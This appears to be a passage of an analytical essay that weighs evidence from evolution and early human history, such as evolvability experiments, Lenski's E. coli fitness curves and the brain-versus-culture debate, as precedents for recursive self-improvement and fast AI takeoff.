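Sex changes the search by recombining genes. In a population of clones, a good mutation is stuck with any bad ones in the same genome, and good mutations in different individuals compete because they cannot be combined. Sexual recombination can separate good mutations from bad ones and bring good ones together. *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations* (2012) reports the first effect in yeast but says the second is probably more important overall. Researchers have also engineered *E. coli* to recombine constantly and mutate more often. These bacteria adapt faster in the laboratory than ordinary *E. coli*, according to *Divergent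 Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2020), which adds that biologists still disagree about whether natural selection tunes such rates.

Development, the process that builds a body from genes, affects what each mutation can do. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call their theory of this "facilitated variation". *Facilitated Variation* (2008) explains that the way an organism is built makes some kinds of change much more likely than others, so a small random mutation has a good chance of producing a large and useful result. One reason is modularity, which lets one part change without disturbing the others. Another is what Kirschner and Gerhart call exploratory behaviour. Growing blood vessels and nerves spread out and keep the connections that work, rather than following a fixed map. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, they grow to fit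 it, so one mutation is enough to make a working longer leg.

Evolution has therefore produced traits that affect later evolution, but this doesn't show that selection favored them for that effect, which could be a by-product. Repair enzymes may exist simply because most mutations are harmful, and flexible development may exist because embryos have to cope with accidents.

### Why selection for evolvability is indirect

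Unlike a gene that makes a gazelle run faster, which helps nearly every gazelle that carries it, a gene that raises the mutation rate does nothing useful by itself. A few of its carriers get a good mutation and more get a bad one, and natural selection can act on the gene only through these results. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection*, explains that such indirect selection works only under restrictive conditions.

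A simple model in Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues' *Wanted* (2026) shows why. In the model, a trait's best value is 0, and fitness falls by the square of the distance from it. An organism at −2 is therefore 4 units of fitness below the best. If random variation moves one offspring 0.4 towards the optimum, to −1.6, the shortfall is 2.56, a gain of 1.44. If it moves another 0.4 away from the optimum, to −2.4, the shortfall is 5.76, a loss of 1.76. The average effect is −0.16, or minus the square of 0.4. The average effect of random variation in this model is minus its variance, however badly adapted the organism is.

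More variation is therefore harmful on average, and a gene that causes it (a mutator gene) can spread only if the rare successes multiply enough to make up for the failures. This requires the gene to be passed on with the good mutations it causes. In bacteria that reproduce by cloning, the two stay in the same genome, so the mutator gene spreads along with the good mutation, a process biologists call hitch-hiking.

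Sexual reproduction separates a mutator from the good mutations it causes. If the two genes are on different chromosomes and the mutator is rare, offspring that inherit the good mutation have a one-in-two chance of also inheriting the mutator. After ten generations, only about one copy in a thousand of the good mutation is still with the mutator that caused it (1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024). The good mutation can spread through the whole population while the mutator hardly becomes more common.

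*Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* (Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski, 2011) tested this prediction in diploid yeast, which has two copies of each chromosome. The mutator became more common in every asexual population and nearly took over some of them within 150 generations. In the matching sexual populations it declined towards extinction. This fits the theory, but the mutator also immediately reduced the yeast's fitness, by enough to explain the decline even if sex had no effect. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about recombination than it first appears.

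Even in clones, a mutator's advantage rarely lasts. Wagner points out that once a population has adapted to its surroundings, nearly all new mutations are harmful, and selection starts to remove the mutator. Weinreich and colleagues note that genes that lower the mutation rate often take over in well-adapted asexual populations. Evolvability gained through a higher mutation rate therefore doesn't build up from one round of adaptation to the next.

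Selection can improve evolvability more easily when a mutation helps its carrier now and also makes later improvement more likely, because selection then doesn't have to act on evolvability alone. Wagner describes an experiment on a protein that glows yellow. For four generations, the researchers kept only the brightest 20% of cells in some populations, and anything that glowed yellow in others. They then selected every population for green light. The populations that had faced the tougher selection for yellow turned green faster and more strongly. Their mutations had helped the protein fold into its proper shape, which made it brighter and also let it tolerate further mutations. Most of the benefit for later evolution came from this tolerance rather than from the greater brightness.

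### A gene that switches on and off

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) tested whether selection could build evolvability step by step. The experiment made whole lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* compete. The bacterium can take two forms: one that makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid, and one that makes no cellulose and invades the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour mutants of the other form.

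Each lineage started in one form and had to produce a mutant of the other form within a fixed time, six days in one direction and three in the other. The researchers used a single mutant colony to start the next round, in which the lineage had to switch back. When a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The experiment had four populations of eight lineages each and took three years.

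One population died out at the 48th switch. In two others, ordinary mutators took over. They descended from a lineage with a broken repair gene, and their mutation rates were 300 and 350 times higher than before. In the fourth population, the overall mutation rate didn't change, but the lineages became much better at switching. The researchers traced 548 mutations in 84 genes and found that one gene accounted for 306 of the 520 switches. In 186 of these, the bacteria had gained or lost copies of the same seven-letter stretch of DNA.

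Cells read the DNA of a gene three letters at a time, so seven extra letters shift everything that follows and disable the gene. Removing them repairs it. When a sequence appears twice in a row, the copying machinery can easily slip and add or drop a repeat. The first duplication therefore turned the gene off and made it easier to turn back on. With one extra copy, such shifts occurred at about 450 times the original rate, and with five extra copies, at more than 10,000 times. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that died out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

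The switch emerged from the combined effects of many mutations, each of which helped the bacteria immediately. The gene had already accumulated 24 mutations, each turning it on or off when the bacteria needed to switch. Some had made up for earlier damage by making the cell read the gene more often, and DNA that a cell reads often is more likely to slip.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave 32 lineages with one extra copy 24 hours to make each switch, in populations a thirtieth of the size. Most made the first switch by dropping the extra copy, and all of those that did died out the next day because they could no longer switch back quickly. The lineages that survived ten switches had eight extra copies on average and as many as 16.

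This is good evidence that selection can improve part of its own search, because it had made useful mutations far more common without raising the mutation rate everywhere else. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, presents the result as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight, but the paper more carefully calls evolution "a blind process". The same two challenges had alternated for years, so a lineage could prepare for the next one by keeping a record of the last. The experiment provides no evidence that the bacteria would have been ready for a challenge their ancestors had never met.

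They did gain one wider advantage, apparently because bacteria that switched early had more time to adapt in other ways. Among switches from the mat-forming type, 21% of those that used the repeated sequence came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of the others. Some of these mutations were useful.

Barnett and colleagues describe their selection regime as contrived, because they strictly enforced the death of failing lineages. They think similar conditions occur in nature when bacteria face an immune system, and disease-causing bacteria do have many switches of this type. But the result may not generalise far. In the simulations of *The variability of evolvability* (2025), whether evolvability evolved depended on which designs were within reach and how fit they were, as well as on the pattern of environmental change.

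### Less fit bacteria that won

Selection can also favour evolvability when nobody makes lineages compete. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from the same ancestor, on a small amount of glucose. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into fresh liquid, where it multiplies a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

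For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four clones from generation 500 of one population. Two belonged to a group that later took over, and two to groups that died out. The eventual winners were then 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If the gap had stayed the same, the winners would have disappeared within about 350 generations.

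The winners had either been lucky or had more room to improve. To find out which, the researchers replayed this part of the experiment 40 times, starting ten new populations from each clone. After 883 generations, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than the losers' descendants. Some losers' descendants beat some winners' descendants, but luck in the original population could not explain the average difference.

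Both the winners and the losers had a mutation in a gene that affects how DNA coils, and the two mutations changed neighbouring amino acids in the same protein. But the losers' mutation, though it helped at first, cancelled the benefit of a later mutation in another gene, *spoT*. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 populations descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers, even though the winners didn't mutate faster. Since 14 of the winners' populations had no *spoT* mutation, other interactions probably mattered too.

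*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* (2012) points out that the researchers measured fitness over about a day at the start and end of the replay, and did not directly measure long-term success. The larger limitation for a comparison with recursive self-improvement is that the winning lineage had better prospects by accident. Selection kept that lineage, but there is no sign that selection then improved those prospects further.

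### Gains that never stop but keep shrinking

Lenski's experiment also shows what happens when evolution works on the same problem for a very long time. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) measured fitness over 50,000 generations by making evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor. Fitness kept rising, but ever more slowly. They compared two curves that could describe this, one that levels off at a ceiling and a power law that slows down forever without reaching one. The power law fitted better. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give its formula as

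w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. By this formula, the first 10,000 generations raised fitness by 46%, while the 10,000 from generation 50,000 to 60,000 should raise it by only 1.7%. Once the experiment has been running for a while, each doubling of its total length adds only about 7%.

Lenski and colleagues then tested the prediction with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness in nine of the populations rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%.

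The power law is also a solution of the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with a returns exponent r of 1 − 1/0.095, or about −9.5. Because the exponent is negative, even the absolute gain per generation shrinks, and by generation 50,000 it was about 1/150 of its initial size. The exact exponent depends on how one measures fitness, but the slowdown is robust. When Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, the ranking of the populations changed at almost every point, but the long-term trend did not.

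Several populations improved their search by becoming mutators, which have higher mutation rates. They gained fitness faster than the others, but their gains also shrank over time. One explanation is that a beneficial mutation helps a well-adapted bacterium less than a poorly adapted one. However, *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) warns that a slowing curve alone gives little indication of its cause, since several models produce similar curves.

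The −9.5 exponent should not be generalized to all evolution. The slowdown is evidence about a search with a fixed goal, because these bacteria face one unchanging problem, with glucose as their intended food, while organisms in nature keep facing new problems. One population did evolve the ability to eat citrate, another chemical in the liquid, but the 2015 measurements exclude it because the standard test no longer works for it. The curve therefore omits the most dramatic innovation in the experiment.

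### Has evolution accelerated?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argues in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that evolution as a whole has sped up because it uses the results of each stage to create the next. Cells took about a billion years to evolve, most major groups of animals appeared within some tens of millions of years, and humans evolved much faster still. Technology then continued the trend. When Kurzweil plots the time between milestones against how long ago they happened, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line.

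However, he chose the milestones in hindsight, which can itself make change appear to accelerate. Suppose somebody picks one event from 4 billion years ago, one from 400 million, one from 40 million, and so on. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, so events seem to accelerate towards the present, whatever they are. People tend to choose events in roughly this way, because recent ones have left better records and seem more important to them. A historian living 400 million years ago who chose events the same way would have seen an acceleration towards that date.

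Kurzweil later combined fifteen lists from different sources and found the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on one person's taste. But the lists can share a bias, because everyone who made one was looking back from almost the same moment.

A better list would have a rule for what belongs on it, and the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry provided one in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They looked for changes in how organisms store and pass on information. In many of these changes, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. Their list runs from replicating molecules enclosed in compartments, through chromosomes and the genetic code, to complex cells, sex, multicellular organisms, animal colonies and human language.

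Several of these are the best examples of evolution changing its own basic search procedure. Chromosomes linked genes so that they were inherited together, the genetic code separated the stored instructions from the proteins that do the work, and sex let good mutations from different lineages combine.

The timing of these transitions is less helpful to Kurzweil. The first few happened within roughly a billion years of the Earth's formation, since they came before the oldest widely accepted fossils of cells, which are about 3.5 billion years old. Complex cells don't appear in the fossil record until nearly two billion years after those fossils. The later gaps do get shorter, but the longest one came after DNA, proteins and cells had already evolved. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and most never did; bacteria, for example,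 are still single cells.

Some improvements to evolution's search probably made new kinds of organism possible. It is much harder to tell whether they also produced a steady acceleration, because nobody has a measure of progress that applies to both the genetic code and an ant colony.

### Was the search procedure fixed?

Yudkowsky's case that recursive self-improvement would be unprecedented depends on distinguishing what a search produces from the procedure it uses. Evolution's products become more complex because genes build on earlier genes, but he argues that its search procedure has hardly changed. He accepts DNA, cells and sex as exceptions, and thinks their rarity and enormous effects support his view. If a few simple improvements to the procedure could start new eras in the history of life, a process that could redesign its whole procedure might do far more.

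The experiments suggest a small correction, because mutation rates and biases change often. In Barnett's bacteria, the mutation rate at one gene changed by a factor of 10,000 within three years. The broader rule of varying at random and keeping whatever reproduces stayed the same, but partly because it is described so broadly. An AI laboratory that redesigned everything it did would still be trying ideas and keeping the ones that worked. To show that evolution's fixed rule held it back, one has to say what a better rule would do differently.

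Tyler's counterexample, sexual selection, can create a feedback loop, and the biologist Ronald Fisher described how such a loop could run away. If peahens prefer long tails, a choosy mother's sons tend to inherit long tails, and her daughters tend to inherit the preference. The trait and the preference then strengthen each other until the tails become too dangerous for the birds that carry them.

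But a runaway loop of this kind can lengthen tails without improving the way evolution searches. If early humans preferred clever partners, their brains could have improved faster as a result, but new variants would still have come from mutation and recombination. Many of their preferences were presumably for health, looks or loyalty instead. Brains had larger effects on one another through learning and culture.

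### Blind search and deliberate design

Natural selection cannot give up an advantage now for a larger one later. The losing *E. coli* lineages had the genetic change that was better in the short term, but it left them worse off later. An engineer who knew how the two genes interacted could have avoided this outcome.

Evolution also has no model of what it is changing. In mammals, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart, and comes back up. In a giraffe, this detour is several metres long. Anyone with a diagram would see the shorter route, but selection acts only on the giraffes that exist.

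Evolution also can't easily take the animal apart to fix the problem, as an engineer could with a machine, because a lineage needs a living, fertile organism at every stage. This rules out most large redesigns, but the restriction is not absolute. Gene duplication, for example, gives an organism a spare copy of a gene that can change while the original keeps working, and slightly harmful mutations sometimes survive long enough to lead to something useful.

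Given these handicaps, a deliberate designer could plausibly improve minds much faster than evolution did, but it doesn't follow that the designer could keep improving them at an increasing rate. Evolution also has advantages. Each of Lenski's flasks holds hundreds of millions of bacteria, all tested at once under exactly the conditions in which they have to succeed. An AI laboratory can afford to train far fewer large models, and its tests are imperfect substitutes for real use.

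Today's AI researchers are also less like the engineer with a diagram than the comparison suggests. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* describes neural networks as incomprehensible inside, with parts that people cannot modify as they would an ordinary machine's. Researchers understand the training procedure much better than the networks it produces. They can plan changes to the procedure, which natural selection never could, but they have to run it to see the results.

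### Evolution's answers to the four questions

1. The output does improve the improver, but only occasionally. Evolution has changed mutation rates, invented sex and produced bodies that vary in useful ways. Many of these changes may be by-products, and higher mutation rates often disappear again once they stop being useful.

2. The fixed part is the dependence on blind variation and present reproductive success. No organism before humans could propose a change to its own genes because it expected the change to help.

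3. One round takes an organism's generation, which is less than four hours in Lenski's flasks and about 25 years in humans. The 60,000 generations that took Lenski's bacteria about 25 years would take people 1.5 million years. Rounds became much longer in the lineage that led to humans, as single cells gave way to large animals that mature slowly. Selection for evolvability is slower still, because a lineage has to evolve for some time before its greater potential makes any difference.

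4. Progress depends on what one measures. Fitness gains faded in an unchanging environment, even in populations that mutated faster. Over billions of years, new ways of storing and combining genes opened up new forms of life, but the long and uneven gaps between them do not establish a returns exponent above 1.

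## The human brain and cumulative culture

People who expect AI to jump suddenly past human ability most often cite the rise of humans as a precedent. Animals had brains for more than 500 million years before any of them lit a fire. Then one group of apes spread over the whole planet, too quickly for evolution to have redesigned much of the brain. If a modest change to a brain could have that effect, a modest change to an AI might too. But for most of their history, people lived much as their grandparents had, even though their brains were probably capable of learning algebra. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the human rise came from the brain and how much from what people later taught one another.

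### A large brain and a long wait

A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of roughly 400 cubic centimetres and a human's about 1,350. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, puts the ratio at roughly three, while Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts it at around four. The two brains have nearly all the same parts, though some, such as the prefrontal cortex, are larger in humans.

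The dates below are approximate. The last column gives the share of the time since the two lineages separated that still lay ahead.

| Event | Years ago | Time still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages separate | 7 million | 100% |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 47% |
| *Homo erectus* appears | 1.9 million | 27% |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | 300,000 | 4% |
| Farming begins | 12,000 | 0.2% |
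| First practical steam engines | 300 | 0.004% |

The delay between the brain and the technology doesn't depend on which events are listed, although choosing events in hindsight can make a list like this seem to accelerate. Nobody farmed for the first 96% of our species' history. The earliest skulls are longer and lower than today's, so the brain may have kept changing for a while, but skulls had their present shape by 35,000 years ago at the latest, more than 20,000 years before farming.

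Brain size alone explains little. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only humans have built spaceships. Falk (1990), in *Brain evolution in Homo*, quotes the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that a cubic centimetre of chimpanzee cortex is not equivalent to one of human cortex, because the brain's wiring changed as well as its size. Schoenemann (2010), in *The Meaning of Brain Size*, wrote that how to interpret these changes in size was still a major unresolved question.

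### Trying things out in the head

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a well-known version of the comparison in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Natural selection tests each design in the world, and animals with bad designs die. People can first simulate a design in their heads. A hunter can work out in a minute whether a longer spear would be too heavy to throw. Vinge thought this ability let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster would make the future as radically different from the human past as people are from other animals.

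The possible gain in speed is very large. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one sentence every five seconds, they would have spoken about a trillion sentences. Yudkowsky calculates that an ordinary processor in 2013 could perform a hundred times as many operations in a single day, one after another. This gives an idea of how much room there is for greater speed, but it doesn't directly compare thinking speeds, because a sentence takes far more thought than a single operation such as a multiplication.

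Simulation can't be the whole explanation for the human rise, because people could presumably do it throughout those 300,000 years. It also depends on what people already know. The hunter could imagine a longer spear because he had thrown hundreds of shorter ones, but he could not have imagined a working steam engine, since nobody had yet discovered how steam behaves under pressure. Faster thinking should therefore help most in fields such as mathematics, where people already know the rules. Yudkowsky points out that doubling the speed at which astronomers think might not speed up their research, because they would still have to wait for telescope time.

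### Did better brains stop paying?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tries to turn Good's argument into a question about returns on investment. He asks how much a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself, and how much it can gain by using that improvement to make the next one.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k was below 1. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second,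 because each round would have been much shorter with the same gain per round.

Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate k, but nobody understands minds that well, so Yudkowsky looks for hints in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape that walked upright, and *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million more. If each improvement in the brain had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first, unless the brain improved much less during it.

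Brain volumes offer a rough check. These three had brains of about 450, 900 and 1,350 cubic centimetres. Each step added 450 cubic centimetres, but the second took less time, so growth sped up from about 140 cubic centimetres per million years to 250. The percentage growth rate hardly changed, rising from 24% to 25% per million years. Whether brain growth accelerated therefore depends on the measure, but it did not slow on either one.

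Yudkowsky finds another hint in the brain's energy use. A human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and save the energy. Brains instead grew as they became more efficient, so the benefits of additional thinking must have outweighed the energy it required. Economists call the same effect in markets the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that their total spending on it rises.

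Natural selection also limits how small the benefits can have been. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread to everyone, or about 22,000 years in humans. A mutation with a 0.3% advantage would take ten times as long, and each new copy would have only a 0.6% chance of spreading at all. If the benefits of successive improvements had fallen steeply, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

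Yudkowsky acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. Natural selection depends on how many descendants people have, not how well they think, so if people competed for mates by being clever, someone only slightly cleverer than the neighbours might have had many more children. Selection for intelligence probably also became stronger over time, which could have hidden any growing difficulty in improving it. He writes that a fourfold difference in brain size "tells us very little", because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work. He thinks the size difference only counts against models in which each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

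The evidence is also limited because it stops at the human level, while an intelligence explosion would take place above it. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that natural selection had stopped strongly favouring size. Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason why minds should suddenly become harder to improve just above the human level. This is reasonable, because the first species able to accumulate knowledge would have begun as soon as it could, and there is no reason to expect its intelligence at that point to have been near the limit of what minds can do.

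The most serious difficulty is with the next step of Yudkowsky's argument, that progress should accelerate once a mind takes over from natural selection and improves itself. The fossil record shows only how brains changed under natural selection. Early humans didn't design brains, so we can't use the record to measure how much better a slightly smarter designer would be at designing them.

### What natural selection favoured

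The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the jump in human abilities looks sudden because natural selection had not previously favoured those abilities. Chimpanzees don't survive by doing science or passing on inventions. There may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at both, but these spread only once they helped with survival. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales shoot up overnight even though the products haven't improved.

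AI companies are constantly trying to make their systems useful. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, they have a strong incentive to find and use it early. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had not favoured the ability to build nuclear power stations in humans either. It had favoured chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear physics. He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim directly for general ability.

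Christiano's reply holds only to the extent that developers know what to look for. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems given to a version of GPT-3. Its score on one set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model had not changed, so it already had the ability, which had gone unused despite a strong commercial reason to find it. However, the gain was in one kind of task, and other developers soon copied the method. Such jumps can happen even when developers are constantly trying to make models more useful, but one as large as the human jump would require them to overlook something important for a long time.

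Smooth progress could also be quick. Brains have been evolving for 500 million years, and seven million years is 1.4% of that time. AI research was 67 years old when Astral Codex Ten made this comparison, and 1.4% of 67 years is about 11 months. AI need not progress at the same relative speed as brain evolution, and Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison "very unlikely and forced". But it illustrates how a process with many intermediate steps can still leave people little time to react.

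### Knowledge that outlives its discoverer

Most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies, except for a few habits that others have copied. The AI researcher Quintin Pope discussed this loss in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in what AI can do, which its safety training fails to keep up with. Pope argued that brains learn far faster than genes change, but that nearly all of this learning was lost each generation until culture let humans pass it on. He said AI training has no comparable loss to fix, because it changes the network directly and developers start from what people have already written down.

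A simple model shows how much knowledge culture could accumulate without any change in the brain. Suppose each generation makes ten discoveries and passes on a fixed share, p, of everything it knows. Knowledge then levels off at 10/(1 − p) discoveries, which is 20 if each generation passes on half of what it knows, 100 if it passes on 90%, and 1,000 if it passes on 99%.

Now suppose that knowledge also helps people discover more. Each generation passes on 90% of what it knows and adds ten discoveries as before, plus more equal to 5% of the old total. The total levels off at 200. If the 5% becomes 15%, the total never levels off and eventually grows by about 5% a generation. As in Fermi's reactor, a small change carries the process past a threshold.

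Robin Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky is of this kind. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, an Overcoming Bias post, he argues that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Humans had language, free hands and wide ranges, so they could pass on more than chimpanzees and make more use of it. He therefore sees no need for a large advantage in brain design to explain why humans were more successful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributes language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain.

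Yudkowsky agrees that the genetic changes were modest. In a 2011 debate at a private event, transcribed in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, he said that the time since the split from chimpanzees was too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Both men therefore think that small changes in the brain led to very large results. Hanson asked how many more such changes there are to find. In his view, the existence of one that made culture possible does not imply that there are many more for a programmer in a basement to discover.

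The brain and culture may also have driven each other's development. DeLong's *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape* discusses why humans evolved large brains, which use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous. Such brains seem larger than needed to control fire and make a few stone tools. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes that imitation and culture came first. Once there was useful knowledge to copy, better learners did better, and the benefits of larger brains began to outweigh the drawbacks. If so, it makes little sense to credit the whole jump to the brain or culture alone.

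Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had reached a conclusion close to Pope's in a published conversation with Yudkowsky. Ngo had once found the human takeoff a fairly convincing reason to expect AI to take off too. After thinking about the details, he decided that the human takeoff came partly from a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied to Pope that culture was one new and faster way of improving, and that capable AI systems might find others. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in *Sharp Left Turn discourse* (2025) that people created language, mathematics and science with no teacher and no existing library. The systems Pope had in mind learned mostly from human work, so a system that could keep making discoveries and building on them by itself would still be a large change.

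AI systems also waste work by losing what they have learned. An AI agent may spend hours working out how to fix a program, and the next agent will have to start again unless somebody saves the solution. Developers can save solutions or train later models on them, but much is still lost. Better ways of keeping this knowledge might help AI systems build on earlier work, as culture helped people do.

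Yudkowsky anticipated part of this dispute in 2013. He argued that people pass on knowledge badly, through years of talking and reading, and that thousands of copies of Einstein that could transfer complete skills to each other would do far better. On this view, humanity might be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold. He also gave the opposing argument, that the first 1% might bring most of the benefit. In the model above, improving transmission from 90% to 99% helps far more than improving it from nothing to 50%. But the model assumes that discoveries never get harder, which favours Yudkowsky's side.

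If Pope's argument is right, the human jump is poor evidence that an AI will leap ahead during ordinary training. He did not deny that AI could take off quickly if it did the research on better AI, and his argument leaves that kind of recursive self-improvement to be judged on other evidence.

### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding goes further and argues that the human jump cannot happen again. People went from no symbolic language to having one, and from no technology that builds on earlier technology to a great deal of it. He calls these steps from zero to one. Physicists can already predict the positions of the planets, for example. A superintelligence might predict them more precisely, but it cannot repeat the step from no physics to physics.

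Vinding adds that the leap happened between early humans and people today, not when the human lineage split from the chimpanzees. Better tools, such as telescopes and books, led to more knowledge, which led to better tools. He calls this a story of "recursive self-improvement" by a network of people and tools. In a separate post, *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, he also rejects the idea that humans crossed a single threshold of intelligence. He describes the brain as one tool in a set that includes upright walking, vocal cords and nimble hands.

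Yudkowsky replies that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed all the important thresholds, especially since he can name some that it hasn't, such as the ability to rewrite its own mental code or run its mind on more hardware. He also asks why, if language was the decisive step, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing.

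Vinding uses chess to suggest that people are closer to the top than they may think. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest any person has reached is 2,882. He cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3,600. On those estimates, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfection. But chess is a small, closed game in which no player can do better than never making a mistake, while research has no such obvious ceiling.

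One way to test how much tools and knowledge can do without a human brain is to give them to an ape. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate with symbols by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that even Kanzi did not become a scientist. Hanson replied that chimpanzees could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders, and that they lack social skills more than intelligence. That might explain why people don't employ chimpanzees in manual jobs such as carrying loads, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why none of them does algebra.

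The other half of the test is a human brain without accumulated culture, and the long period before farming shows roughly what such a brain produces. Human technology needs both the brain and the culture, so the credit can't be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. For predicting AI, it is more useful to ask what a better brain would achieve with the culture that already exists.

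Fairly small differences between brains seem to matter a great deal when there is plenty of knowledge to work with. The mathematician John von Neumann lived in the same culture as his colleagues, and his scientific output was many times that of an average person. Education and opportunity account for some of this, but Yudkowsky notes that there is no sign he needed a brain even twice the average size. Vinding accepts that differences between brains matter, though he doubts that they lie on a single scale.

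### Looking back from a planet where it worked

Everyone who studies the evolution of intelligence lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, and this would be true even if it almost never evolved elsewhere. Observers may therefore conclude that the process was easier than it was. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this worry in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), and Yudkowsky summarises their analysis with a story about locks.

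If many people each try to open five locks in five hours, and one lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred, nearly everyone will fail. The few who succeed will have been lucky with every lock. On average, they will have spent about as long on the ten-hour lock as on the hundred-hour one, so we can't work out how hard each lock was from their times.

If evolution had to take several very unlikely steps to produce intelligence, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, however unlikely each one was. With five such steps in 4.5 billion years, a typical gap would be hundreds of millions of years. In the simplest version of this model, the chance that any particular step took less than 7 million years is under 1%. The change from an early ape to a human is therefore unlikely to have been one of them. The origin of life or of complex cells is a much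 better candidate.

Observer selection could therefore badly mislead people about how hard it is to evolve something like a chimpanzee, but much less about how hard it is to get from there to a human. However, the model assumes the steps were independent and had to happen in order. A step that is hard for evolution may also be easy for an engineer. For example, wheels are rare in living things because a half-formed wheel is of little use to an animal.

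### Genes, culture and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues compare AI with human evolution by distinguishing three ways each can improve. In humans, genes set up the brain, culture fills it with knowledge, and cooperation lets people specialise.

| Way of improving | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | A mutation changes how the brain grows | Engineers or AI systems find a better network design, training method or chip |
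| Cultural | A textbook saves students from having to rediscover calculus | A model reuses saved proofs, programs and notes, or trains on what an earlier model produced |
| Cooperative | Farmers grow enough food for someone else to do physics | Specialised agents save computing time, which pays for more agents |

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is a good example of the cultural kind. It became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games. Its basic design stayed the same throughout, much as the human brain did while people developed science.

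Genewein and colleagues illustrate cooperation with the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, even with every physics book available. Cooperation is still the least developed of the three in AI. Specialised agents are often the same general model with different instructions, and they tend to gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation. It is not yet clear whether cooperation will matter as much for AI as it did for people.

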